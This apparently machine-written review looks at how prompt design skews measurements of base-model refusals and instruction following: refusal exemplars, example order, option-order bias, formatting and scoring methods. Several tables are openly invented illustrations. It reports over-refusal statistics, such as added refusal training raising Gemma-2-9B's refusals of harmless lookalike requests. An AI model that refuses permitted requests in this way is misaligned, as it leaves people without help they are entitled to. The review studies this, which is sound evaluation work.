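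An and Kim's fine-tuning experiments have no such preamble. They trained base models on 1,000 ordinary responses, with or without 500 added refusals. They gave some models only the responses in training and gave others the instructions as well. They then tested the models on four sets of unsafe requests. For models trained on responses from the Alpaca dataset, the average refusal rates were as follows.

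| Model | Responses only, no added refusals | Responses only, 500 refusals | With instructions, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 45% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 88% | 92% |

When the instructions were included, the two models refused at almost the same rate. Without them, the smaller model refused about half as often as the larger one. The larger model seems to have been better at inferring which requests the refusals answered, perhaps helped by the reasons the refusals gave. The parallel with few-shot prompting is loose, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. But if exemplars work similarly, a few-shot refusal rate could rise during pretraining only because the model gets better at inferring what the exemplars are for.

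### What a refusal exemplar adds

Whether a model refuses usually depends on the first few words of its answer, which is also where base models and assistants differ most, according to Lin and colleagues' comparison. An exemplar that begins with an apology and "I cannot" makes a similar opening more probable, and once the model has written that opening, it will probably go on to refuse. A single exemplar could therefore have a large effect on the refusal rate.

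None of these studies measured that effect on its own. The closest case is a version of URIAL with only the renewable-energy exemplar, which gave Llama-2-70b a safety rating of 4.88, compared with 4.96 with all three exemplars and 1.50 with a simple template. The refusal exemplar can't have added much there, but the prompt still included the preamble. Llama-2-7b's higher rating with eight exemplars could be due to the extra safety exemplar or to the other four. Huang and colleagues removed all the exemplars at once.

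A direct test would need four prompts, one for each combination of including or omitting the refusal exemplar and the preamble's safety instructions. Where the refusal exemplar is omitted, a harmless exemplar of similar length should replace it so that the number of exemplars stays the same. Running all four on every checkpoint would show how much each part adds and whether that amount changes during training.

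The invented refusal rates below show why a change would matter. They include rates for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?"

| Prompt | Requests | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal exemplar | Harmful | 10% | 40% |
| No refusal exemplar | Harmless | 2% | 4% |
| One refusal exemplar | Harmful | 60% | 65% |
| One refusal exemplar | Harmless | 50% | 8% |

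Between the early and late checkpoints, refusals of harmful requests rise by 30 points without the refusal exemplar but by only 5 with it. The early checkpoint was copying the exemplar almost indiscriminately, whereas the late one has learned when a refusal is appropriate. A developer who tested only harmful requests with the exemplar might miss this and conclude that little had changed. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grows from 10 to 57 points with the exemplar, and from 8 to 36 without it.

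Showing real models more refusals can also make them refuse more harmless requests. In An and Kim's response-only training, the 500 refusals raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from 17% to 32% on harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, and from 42% to 88% on unsafe requests.

Including a refusal exemplar can still be reasonable. A base model can continue a text in many voices, and a developer may want to know whether it can recognise a harmful request after seeing how an assistant refuses. Assistant training might build on that ability. However, a test with a refusal exemplar does not measure the model's tendency to refuse when nothing in the prompt suggests it, and measuring that tendency has its own problems. A published refusal rate should come with the full prompt so that readers can tell which of the two it measures.

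### How much scores vary between sets of exemplars

In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) measured how scores change as exemplars are added. They used eight models from the Pythia, OPT, GPT-Neo and Llama 2 families, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. These are families of base models, but the tasks were classification and choosing the right ending for a passage, not open-ended instructions. For each model and dataset, they drew 20 exemplars at random, put them in 20 random orders, and measured accuracy after adding each exemplar. They repeated this with five different draws.

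On average, accuracy rose over roughly the first eight exemplars and then levelled off. In single runs, however, it still rose and fell sharply as the count approached 20. On nearly every model and dataset, adding one exemplar could raise or lower accuracy considerably, depending on the exemplar. Using more exemplars therefore doesn't guarantee that a single prompt will give a typical score. Some of the variation came from the order of the exemplars.

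Schoch and Ji also looked for reliable exemplars. Using Llama-2-13B and a question-answering dataset, they selected six exemplars associated with high accuracy across many runs and six associated with low accuracy. Changing the number or order of exemplars affected scores much less with either group than with random exemplars. However, when the prompt had more than one exemplar, random ones gave higher accuracy than even the high-accuracy group. The researchers considered this a negative result, but a steady score may be more useful than a high one for tracking checkpoints. The score must still respond to changes in the model, though, and the low-accuracy exemplars also gave steady scores, at about the level the model reached with no exemplars.

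Assistant training doesn't seem to remove the dependence on exemplars. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five assistants, and no base models, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the prompt contained a single exemplar, its label significantly affected accuracy for most of the models. They did best when the exemplar's answer was that the sentence did follow. A few representative exemplars that covered the possible answers worked at least as well as larger numbers. A probe whose only exemplar is a refusal could be similarly biased, because it also shows only one kind of answer.

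For open-ended instructions, the source of the exemplars also matters. Zhao and colleagues drew random exemplars from SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers, using five random seeds. On average, three of these exemplars worked about as well as URIAL's for the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 and better for Llama-3.1-8B. Three exemplars from a lower-quality dataset did worse than URIAL's. Carefully written exemplars are therefore not essential, and a researcher could build many comparable prompts by drawing from a high-quality dataset.

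Searching that pool for the highest score is riskier. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth exemplar for URIAL and chose the one that scored best on MT-Bench. Adding it raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61 and Mistral-7B-v0.2's from 7.00 to 7.52. On a different benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, the same change raised Llama's win rate from 7.28% to 8.61% but lowered Mistral's from 8.22% to 7.53%, so some of the gain was specific to the test used for the search. Exemplars chosen because they work well at one checkpoint could similarly favour that checkpoint, so it is safer to choose them before looking at any scores.

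Drawing exemplars at random also leaves the number of refusals to chance. Suppose one in ten exemplars in a large pool is a refusal, and each prompt has three exemplars. About 73% of prompts will contain no refusal, and 27% will contain at least one. If the refusal rates are those in the invented table, and two refusals have the same effect as one, the rise is 30 points for the first group and 5 for the second. The average rise is 23 points, with a standard deviation of 11 points between prompts. Averaging over eight prompts reduces the standard error from this variation to about 4 points.

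More prompts would make that average more precise, but its value would still depend on the pool. If half the pool were refusals, 88% of prompts would contain at least one, and the average rise between the same two checkpoints would be only 8 points. A researcher can avoid this by fixing the number of refusals in each prompt and reporting results separately for prompts with and without refusals.

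## The order of examples and answer options

Reordering the examples in a prompt can produce a very different score. Researchers first measured this on base models in 2021, using tasks much simpler than following instructions.

### The first measurements

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested three sizes of GPT-3, from 2.7 to 175 billion parameters, and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, so guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers drew ten sets of four labelled examples and gave each set to the smallest GPT-3 in all 24 possible orders. Reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. With only two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative example came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

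*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, ranging from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters, on 11 classification datasets. Some orders of four film-review examples gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. The accuracy of larger models varied less on this task, but on another task even models with billions of parameters remained sensitive to order. Adding examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between orders.

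Lu and colleagues also found that an order that works well for one model can work poorly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model but 51.6% with the next size down. When they ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05.

This weakens the case for fixing one order and using it throughout training. Suppose the order shifts scores by a standard deviation of 10 points at each of two checkpoints, and the correlation between the two shifts is ρ. If both checkpoints get the same order, the error in the measured change has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2(1 − ρ)) points. That is 4.5 points if ρ is 0.9, but 13.8 points if ρ is 0.05, which is barely less than the 14.1 points from drawing a new order each time. The correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is probably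 higher than 0.05, but neither study measured it.

### Bias towards recent and frequent answers

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues traced much of the variation to two biases. Models tend to repeat the most frequent answer among the examples (majority-label bias) and answers near the end of the prompt (recency bias). With two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the smallest GPT-3 strongly favoured "Negative". Recency could also outweigh frequency. After three positive reviews and one final negative review, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

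The same biases appeared when the model had to supply a fact instead of choosing a label. With four examples, 50.2% of the smallest GPT-3's answers repeated one of the example answers, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. The model overused the first and second example answers by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 points and the fourth by 16 points.

Majority-label bias also explains why adding a single example can lower accuracy. On a dataset with 14 categories, the smallest GPT-3 scored 36.0% with no examples and 25.9% with one, because it often repeated the category of that example. A third bias, towards words common in the pretraining data, doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

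### Contextual calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The researcher replaces the test item in the prompt with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give every label the same probability. In one example with two reviews in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, which shows how much the prompt and the model's own bias favour that label.

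The general form of the correction is

q = softmax(Wp + b)

where p lists the probabilities of the labels for the real test item and q the corrected ones. The researchers set b to zero and W to a diagonal matrix containing 1 divided by each label's probability for the content-free input. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities without changing their order, so the model's corrected choice is simply the label y with the highest value of

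p(y | test item) / p(y | content-free input)

Suppose the model assigns a review probabilities of 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative". Dividing these by 61.8% and 38.2%, respectively, gives 0.89 and 1.18, so the corrected answer is "Negative". In practice, the researchers averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs.

Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With four film-review examples, the smallest GPT-3 model improved from 59.1% to 79.9%, and the standard deviation between sets of examples fell from 10.2 to 7.8 points. On a news dataset, the largest GPT-3 model improved from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. However, calibration didn't always make scores steadier, and Lu and colleagues found that accuracy still varied greatly between example orders after it was applied.

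This correction could also remove a change in refusals that the researcher wants to measure. Suppose a test compares a fixed refusal with a fixed harmful answer. At an early checkpoint, the refusal's share of the probability is 30% for a harmful request and 20% for "N/A". At a later one, it is 60% and 50%. Without calibration, the model counts as answering at the first checkpoint and refusing at the second. With calibration, it counts as refusing at both, because the correction removes the general rise in refusals. That might be acceptable for testing whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from empty ones, but not for measuring how readily it refuses.

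### Order compared with selection

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering examples with the effect of choosing different ones. They tested 15 models, including base models and assistants. For each model and dataset, they drew ten sets of examples and tried each set in ten orders, with 8 to 28 examples per prompt and 500 test questions.

Changing a set of examples would normally change the order as well, since new examples have no natural place in the old sequence. To keep the two apart, the researchers first sorted every set in a standard way, by label and then alphabetically for classification tasks, and alphabetically for the others. They then applied the same ten rearrangements to every set. If a(i, j) is the accuracy with set i in rearrangement j, the two measures are

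Order sensitivity = average over sets i of the standard deviation of a(i, 1), …, a(i, 10)

Selection sensitivity = average over rearrangements j of the standard deviation of a(1, j), …, a(10, j)

Across all models and datasets, order sensitivity averaged 1.97 percentage points and selection sensitivity 2.25, about 14% more. Larger models tended to be less sensitive to both, with many exceptions. One of the largest effects was for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant on the 14-category dataset, where the standard deviation was 8.8 points for order and 13.2 for selection.

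On five classification datasets, selection sensitivity was only 9% higher than order sensitivity on average, but it was 46% higher on two sets of mathematics problems with free-form answers. Few-shot probes of refusal also use free-form answers, so the choice of exemplars may matter more for them than their order, though mathematics problems are a poor guide to refusals.

The two measures also overlap. Under a given rearrangement, a new set of exemplars puts a different one last, so some of the measured selection sensitivity may come from the effect of a particular exemplar in a particular position. The figures therefore support varying both the exemplars and their order, but they don't show how much of the variation comes from each.

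Li and colleagues found a good order by trying up to 128 orders on separate practice questions, but the best order for one of two sets of mathematics problems was only about average for the other. A researcher who picked an order because it worked well on ordinary instructions would have no reason to expect it to suit harmful requests.

### Why the first and last exemplars matter

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from the last-token embedding, a list of numbers that the final layer produces at the last token of the prompt. In *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) compared these embeddings for prompts that had the same five examples in different orders. The embeddings of prompts with the same first example tended to cluster together, as did those of prompts with the same last example,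 though to a lesser extent. Rearranging the middle examples usually made less difference.

The researchers attribute the first example's influence to the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on tokens before it. The first example can therefore affect how the model processes everything that follows. To test this, they trained small models with and without the mask. Early tokens had an unusually strong influence on the last-token embedding only in models with the mask. The last example's influence seems to depend on both the mask and how the model represents position, but the researchers didn't fully explain it.

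They also proved that, under idealised conditions, two prompts with the same first token end up with the same embedding if the model has enough layers. This theorem is of limited use for probes like URIAL. All URIAL prompts open with the same preamble, so under the theorem every order of the exemplars would give the same result. Real models have a limited number of layers and don't meet the other conditions either.

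A strong influence from the first example is compatible with recency bias. Two prompts with similar embeddings will probably lead to similar answers, but the similarity can't be used to predict which answers. The first example could affect how the model handles the whole task, while the last one makes a particular answer more likely.

The position of the whole block of examples can also matter. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, gave ten chat-format models the same five examples in four places: before or after the general instructions, or just before or after the user's question. On MMLU, average accuracy was between 68.7% and 69.5% for the three positions before the question, with no statistically significant differences, but fell to 45.2% when the examples came after the question. A base-model probe avoids that last position because the prompt has to end where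 the response should begin. The preamble can still go before or after the examples, and the MMLU result suggests that this choice may matter little on average. On some other tasks, the best position varied with the model.

### When the refusal comes last

A probe with three ordinary exemplars followed by a refusal resembles the film-review prompt with three positive examples followed by a negative one. By analogy, recency bias should make a base model refuse more often when the refusal comes last. This is an inference, since none of the studies here varied the position of a single refusal in a base model's prompt.

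Four exemplars have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The refusal appears in each of the four positions in six of them, because the other three exemplars can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The refusal rates below are invented for a case where recency bias is strong at an early checkpoint and weak at a late one.

| Place of the refusal exemplar | Number of orders | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Change |
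|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Second | 6 | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Third | 6 | 25% | 40% | +15 points |
| Last | 6 | 55% | 44% | −11 points |
| Average of all 24 | 24 | 30% | 41% | +11 points |

A researcher who always put the refusal last would conclude that the model had become less likely to refuse, even though refusals rose when the refusal was in any other position. A researcher who picked one order at random and used it throughout would reach the same conclusion a quarter of the time.

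The available evidence on safety is indirect. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) found that the order of examples didn't affect how safe the responses were. It mainly tested OPT base models, but all its examples showed safe responses to unsafe remarks, so every order ended with a safe response. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) found a strong recency bias in how previous exchanges affected assistants' refusals, although none of those exchanges contained a refusal.

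Recency bias may be weaker for refusals than for film-review labels, because the labels are single words that recur exactly, while refusals vary in wording and depend on the request. A prompt that always keeps its examples in the same order can't test this. In the version of URIAL that Huang and colleagues used, for instance, the refusal is always the second of three examples.

### The order of answer options

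Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because a model may favour an option for its letter or position instead of its content. This option-order bias matters for safety tests that measure the misalignment rate, the share of scenarios in which a model picks a misaligned action over an aligned one.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models, including many base models. On 1,000 MMLU questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the four letters, the base model LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on the full test was 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D.

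Many models favour the first option, but not all do. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that Llama and ChatGPT models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites a preference for A across 43 models but describes the direction of the bias as disputed.

Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an answer option's letter from that of its position. For GPT-3.5, they measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points with the letters in their normal order, 5.1 with them shuffled and 1.0 with them removed. The letters therefore seemed to cause most of this model's bias. Some other models, including LLaMA-30B, still had a pronounced position bias without letters.

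Exemplars can change the bias as well. LLaMA-30B tended to avoid C with no exemplars but favoured it with five. A few-shot test with lettered options should therefore also control which letters are correct in the exemplars, since recency and majority-label bias could apply to those letters.

### What reversing the options cancels

The usual way to correct for option order in a two-option test is to give each scenario twice, with the options reversed the second time, and average the results. A model that always chose the first option would then pick the misaligned action in exactly half of the trials. Averaging cancels the preference for the first option, but each individual choice still depends on the order. The invented figures below show how this dependence can distort a trend.

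| Result | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned action in both orders | 15% | 60% |
| Misaligned action in both orders | 5% | 20% |
| First option in both orders | 80% | 20% |
| Misalignment rate, misaligned action first | 85% | 40% |
| Misalignment rate, misaligned action second | 5% | 20% |
| Average misalignment rate | 45% | 30% |

The average falls by 15 points because the model relies less on position, so it makes a misaligned choice half of the time in fewer scenarios. The model's preferences don't improve. Among scenarios where it makes the same choice in both orders, it picks the aligned action three times as often as the misaligned one at both checkpoints. Reporting the first three rows would make this clear. Showing each scenario only once, in a random order, would halve the number of prompts but make those rows impossible to calculate.

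Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an exact formula for this kind of bias. It applies when every option appears equally often in every position:

Unevenness of all choices = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses different content when the order changes. Positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. Both it and the overall unevenness are standard deviations. At the early checkpoint in the table, the flip rate is 0.8 and the model always picks the first option on those questions, so the skew is 0.5 and the overall unevenness is 0.4. If the model had always picked the second option on half of those questions, the overall unevenness would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 0.8.

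Ok and colleagues tested 41 models, some of them base models, on 12 benchmarks. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.95. Choices were also more likely to flip when the two leading options had similar probabilities. If the same pattern holds within a training run, early checkpoints will choose answers by position more often than late ones. Averaging over both orders could then produce a false trend like the one in the table.

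A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can use them instead of counting choices, by multiplying each action's probabilities in the two orders and picking the action with the larger product. If the model favours option A by the same factor in both orders, that factor appears once in each product and cancels, even for a single scenario. It doesn't cancel if the preference for A depends on which action is option A.

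With four options, one reversal cancels only part of a model's letter preference. It swaps A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference for A over D but not a preference for A and D over B and C. In Ok and colleagues' four-option tests, about half of the typical model's letter preference was the kind that one reversal doesn't cancel. Multiplying the probabilities removed about a third of the flips, partly because the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only 2.8 points.

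## Wording and formatting

Changing the text around an instruction can change which of two base models seems to follow instructions better. In *Becoming self-instruct*, AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA, an early family of open base models, with and without a prompt template. The template came from Alpaca, an assistant other researchers had built on LLaMA. It introduces the text as an instruction and ends with a heading for the response. Without the template, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.34 for instruction following and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.31. With it, they scored 0.74 and 0.81. The prompts contained no exemplars.

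### What the 2023 score counts

The Instruction Following Score is the share of a model's responses that read like an answer rather than a continuation of the instruction. AlShikh and colleagues took 7,340 instructions from a collection of chats and cut about half of them off partway through. If the prompt is only "What if", a response that asks for the rest of the question counts as an answer, while "people had 40 legs?" counts as a continuation. A small classifier, which was 97% accurate on its validation data, sorts the responses. The score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or useful, so a refusal and a working scam message would both count as following the instruction.

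The researchers also tried the end of the wrapper on its own, and included a 33-billion-parameter model.

| Text around the instruction | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| End of the wrapper only | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Full wrapper | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Each row ranks the models differently. The largest model comes first with the full wrapper and last with only the wrapper's ending. The choice of instructions is unlikely to explain this change, because the standard error of the difference between two models is below 0.01 if each score covers all 7,340 instructions.

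The full wrapper added 0.40 to the 7-billion-parameter model's score and 0.50 to the 13-billion-parameter model's. This 0.10 difference is an interaction between prompt and model, and it is larger than the gap between the two models' scores in either condition.

When AlShikh and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller models on instructions, scores levelled off at 0.90 to 0.95 after about 8,000 examples. The wrapper alone had already produced most of that gain without changing the weights.

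Mixing up prompts can make a comparison meaningless. The paper's table of scores without a wrapper lists the correct score for LLaMA-7B, 0.34, but its scores for LLaMA-13B (0.81) and LLaMA-33B (0.74) match those models' scores with the wrapper's ending. This is probably a copying error, but readers would conclude that LLaMA-13B answers more than twice as often as LLaMA-7B. The same table lists 0.68 for GPT-2, a much weaker base model, and only 0.62 for an OpenAI model with instruction training. Either GPT-2 also had a wrapper, or the classifier mistook some of its text for answers.

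### Formats with the same meaning

The Alpaca wrapper gives the model useful information by signaling that a response should come next. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) studied changes that add no information, such as different punctuation, spacing and capitalization.

A set of rules generates the formats. Each field in a prompt has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Spaces, line breaks or symbols join the fields, and lists of options also have a numbering style. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same label words. For the sample probe, "Instruction: … Response: …" would be equivalent to "INSTRUCTION - … || RESPONSE - …", but not to "Question: … Answer: …", which uses different words.

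For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the researchers drew ten equivalent formats at random. They used one or five exemplars and kept their selection and order fixed. Most of the models were base models, including three sizes of Llama 2. The model's answer was the valid option with the highest probability. For each task, the researchers calculated

Spread = highest accuracy with any format − lowest accuracy with any format

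The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. On a fifth of the tasks, it was at least 15 points in every test of Llama 2. The largest spread was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter version. Larger models, more exemplars and instruction training did not eliminate the spread.

Newer models are also sensitive to prompt formatting. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on 52 tasks, with two fixed examples in each prompt. The models had 1 to 9 billion parameters and appear to have been instruction-tuned. The researchers also tested two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks.

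| Model | Average spread | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 points | 5.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 points | 5.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |

The larger models had a much smaller spread on average, but it still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Fine-tuning the eight smaller models on varied formats raised their accuracy but significantly reduced the spread for only one of them.

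A spread makes the effect of formatting look larger than a standard deviation does because it is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. In the table, the spread is about three times the standard deviation, as expected for ten draws from a normal distribution. By that ratio, Sclar and colleagues' median spread of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, close to the roughly 2 points that Li and colleagues found for the order and selection of examples. A spread also grows with the number of formats. With 100 formats, a standard deviation of 2.4 points would produce a spread of about 12 points, so spreads from different studies are comparable only if the researchers tried similar numbers of formats.

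Even moderate format effects can reverse a comparison between models. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and found that when one beat the other by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14% probability that the other would win by at least 2 points with a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 test items. A researcher who tested only one format could therefore have found significant evidence that either model was better. Formats that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another, as Lu and colleagues had found for the order of examples.

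### Changing several features at once

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, published a dataset of more than 250 million model outputs for studying combinations of prompt features. They varied five:

- the style of the option labels, such as letters or Roman numerals (6 versions)
- the separator between options (7)
- the order of the options (6)
- the wording of the instruction (13)
- the number of exemplars, either zero or five (2)

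Together these give 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 versions of each question. The researchers took 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Wording and formatting could change accuracy by more than 10 points, and they also changed the ranking of the models. When Habba and colleagues averaged the results over all other features, the wording of the instruction still changed Mistral 7B's accuracy by 8 points. The best format also varied by model. An OLMo model did best when the options were labelled with Greek letters, but these were only the third-best choice for Mistral.

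The most extreme result was OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, which ranged from 1% to 99%. Wording may have contributed little to this range, because some of the option orders always put the correct answer first or last. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% when the correct answer was always first and 0% when it was always last.

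DOVE is also stronger evidence about assistants than about base models, because the example model files on its project page are all from instruction-tuned versions.

### A space at the end of the prompt

Some formatting errors particularly affect base models. The *InfiX-V1* technical report (2026) explains why a single space at the end of a prompt can affect the score.

A space at the end of a prompt can affect the model's answer because of how software divides text into tokens. In most models, a word and the space before it form a single token. If a prompt ends with "Answer:", the model can continue with the token " 42", which includes the space. If the prompt ends with "Answer: ", the space is already a separate token, and the model has to continue with "42" alone. It has rarely encountered this split in training, so it gives the correct continuation a low probability.

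The InfiX developers end each test question exactly as the exemplars do, check how the text splits into tokens, and use the same text for every checkpoint. They give no figure for how much a stray space changes scores.

An extra space at the end of the prompt could affect the probabilities of a refusal and a harmful answer differently. Suppose that after "Response:" a base model gives " I", the first token of a refusal, a probability of 30%, and " Sure", the first token of a harmful answer, 20%. With the extra space, "I" might have a probability of 2% and "Sure" 3%. Both openings are now unlikely, but a test that compares them would count the model as complying.

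The extra space might not have the same effect at every checkpoint, even if it is always kept. An early checkpoint may have learned only weakly where spaces go, while a later one has learned that a separate space almost never comes before a word, so the extra space could lower late scores more than early ones.

### How much exemplars help

Exemplars can reduce these problems by showing the model the format as well as the task. The InfiX developers note that base models follow exemplars more than written instructions about answer format. Habba and colleagues found that with five exemplars, accuracy consistently varied less between formats than with none. But it still varied by more than 20 points on every dataset in their main comparison, and on some datasets the exemplars hardly helped.

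Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that doesn't depend on right or wrong answers. They wrote several versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, and collected the model's response to each, y₁ to y_N. They then measured how much the probability of each response changed when another version of the prompt came before it:

ψ = average over all pairs i ≠ j of |log P(y_j | x_i) − log P(y_j | x_j)| / L_j

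Here L_j is the number of tokens in response y_j. If the prompts were interchangeable, ψ would be zero. The POSIX index is the average of ψ over many sets of prompts.

For paraphrased open-ended instructions, the base model Llama 2 7B had an index of 0.252, which corresponds to a change in each token's probability by a factor of e^0.252, or about 1.3. Over a 20-token response, that compounds to a factor of about 150. Adding even one exemplar almost always lowered the index significantly.

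Chatterjee and colleagues also compared base models with the assistants built from them. The table gives their results for open-ended instructions without exemplars. A template change alters the layout of the prompt, and a paraphrase alters its wording.

| Model | Template, base | Template, assistant | Paraphrase, base | Paraphrase, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.202 | 0.164 | 0.252 | 0.660 |
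| Llama 3 8B | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.249 | 0.413 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.217 | 0.124 | 0.242 | 0.296 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.369 | 0.192 | 0.281 | 0.633 |

The assistants were usually less sensitive to templates than their base models, and never more so, but all four were more sensitive to paraphrases. This complicates the finding of *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that assistants are almost always less sensitive. The index may exaggerate the assistants' sensitivity to paraphrases, because when a model puts most of its probability on one way of answering, a small change in that answer can produce a large change in log-probability. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that instruction training improves average performance but leaves prompt sensitivity largely intact.

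These results mean that sensitivity to layout and sensitivity to wording could change in different directions across a series of training checkpoints. Researchers can't assume that scores become steadier across paraphrases just because they become steadier across templates.

### Whether the scoring causes the sensitivity

Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers, and Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of it does. If a prompt leads a model to write "the second option" instead of "B", a program that looks for the letter will mark a correct answer as wrong. They also criticise tests that compare the probabilities of fixed answers, because the model may be more likely to phrase the right answer another way.

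One study tested seven assistants with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. For five of the benchmarks, it compared conventional scoring with the verdicts of another language model, which received the question, the correct answer and the full response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options. The accuracy of Gemma 2 9B had a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points with this method and 0.5 points with the language model as judge.

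Using the judge also made model rankings more consistent across templates. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the rankings still often differed between templates. On mathematics problems, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, the correlation was already 0.96 and the judge made almost no difference.

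Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark with all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was right with every template or wrong with every template. For the other 27%, whether it was right changed with the template, although many of those changes must have cancelled out in the averages. In a refusal test, the average could likewise stay steady even if the model refused different requests with different templates.

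Seleznyov and colleagues' results support the criticism of rigid matching but not the criticism of comparing probabilities. They scored eight models both by requiring a written answer to match exactly and by picking the option with the highest probability. For all eight, scores varied less across prompt formats with the second method. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points with probabilities.

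That last figure is far from the 28 points that Hua and colleagues found for the same model when they compared probabilities. The two studies used different tasks and formats. Seleznyov and colleagues' exemplars always had the same format as the test item, which may also have shown the model what kind of answer to give. Still, the scoring method can't be assumed to be neutral, and *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that it can add to the measured variation.

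### Whether that objection holds for base models

Hua and colleagues tested no base models. They argue in part that it would be surprising for assistants to be highly sensitive to wording, because instruction training includes many ways of phrasing a task. Base models haven't had that training, although instructions in midtraining data might have a similar effect.

A better scoring method also can't recover an answer the model never gave. Without a wrapper, the LLaMA models produced answer-like responses only about a third of the time. With the wrapper, the score more than doubled. Rigid matching can't explain that increase, because AlShikh and colleagues' classifier judged each response as a whole instead of searching for a particular answer. The classifier makes mistakes, as GPT-2's score may show, but its errors would have to be far more common than on its validation data to produce such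 a large difference.

Lin and colleagues also used a language model to rate safety, but it rated Llama-2-7b much safer with URIAL than with a simple template. These results show that large changes to a prompt can change a base model's behaviour, though they don't show the effect of smaller changes to a prompt that already contains exemplars.

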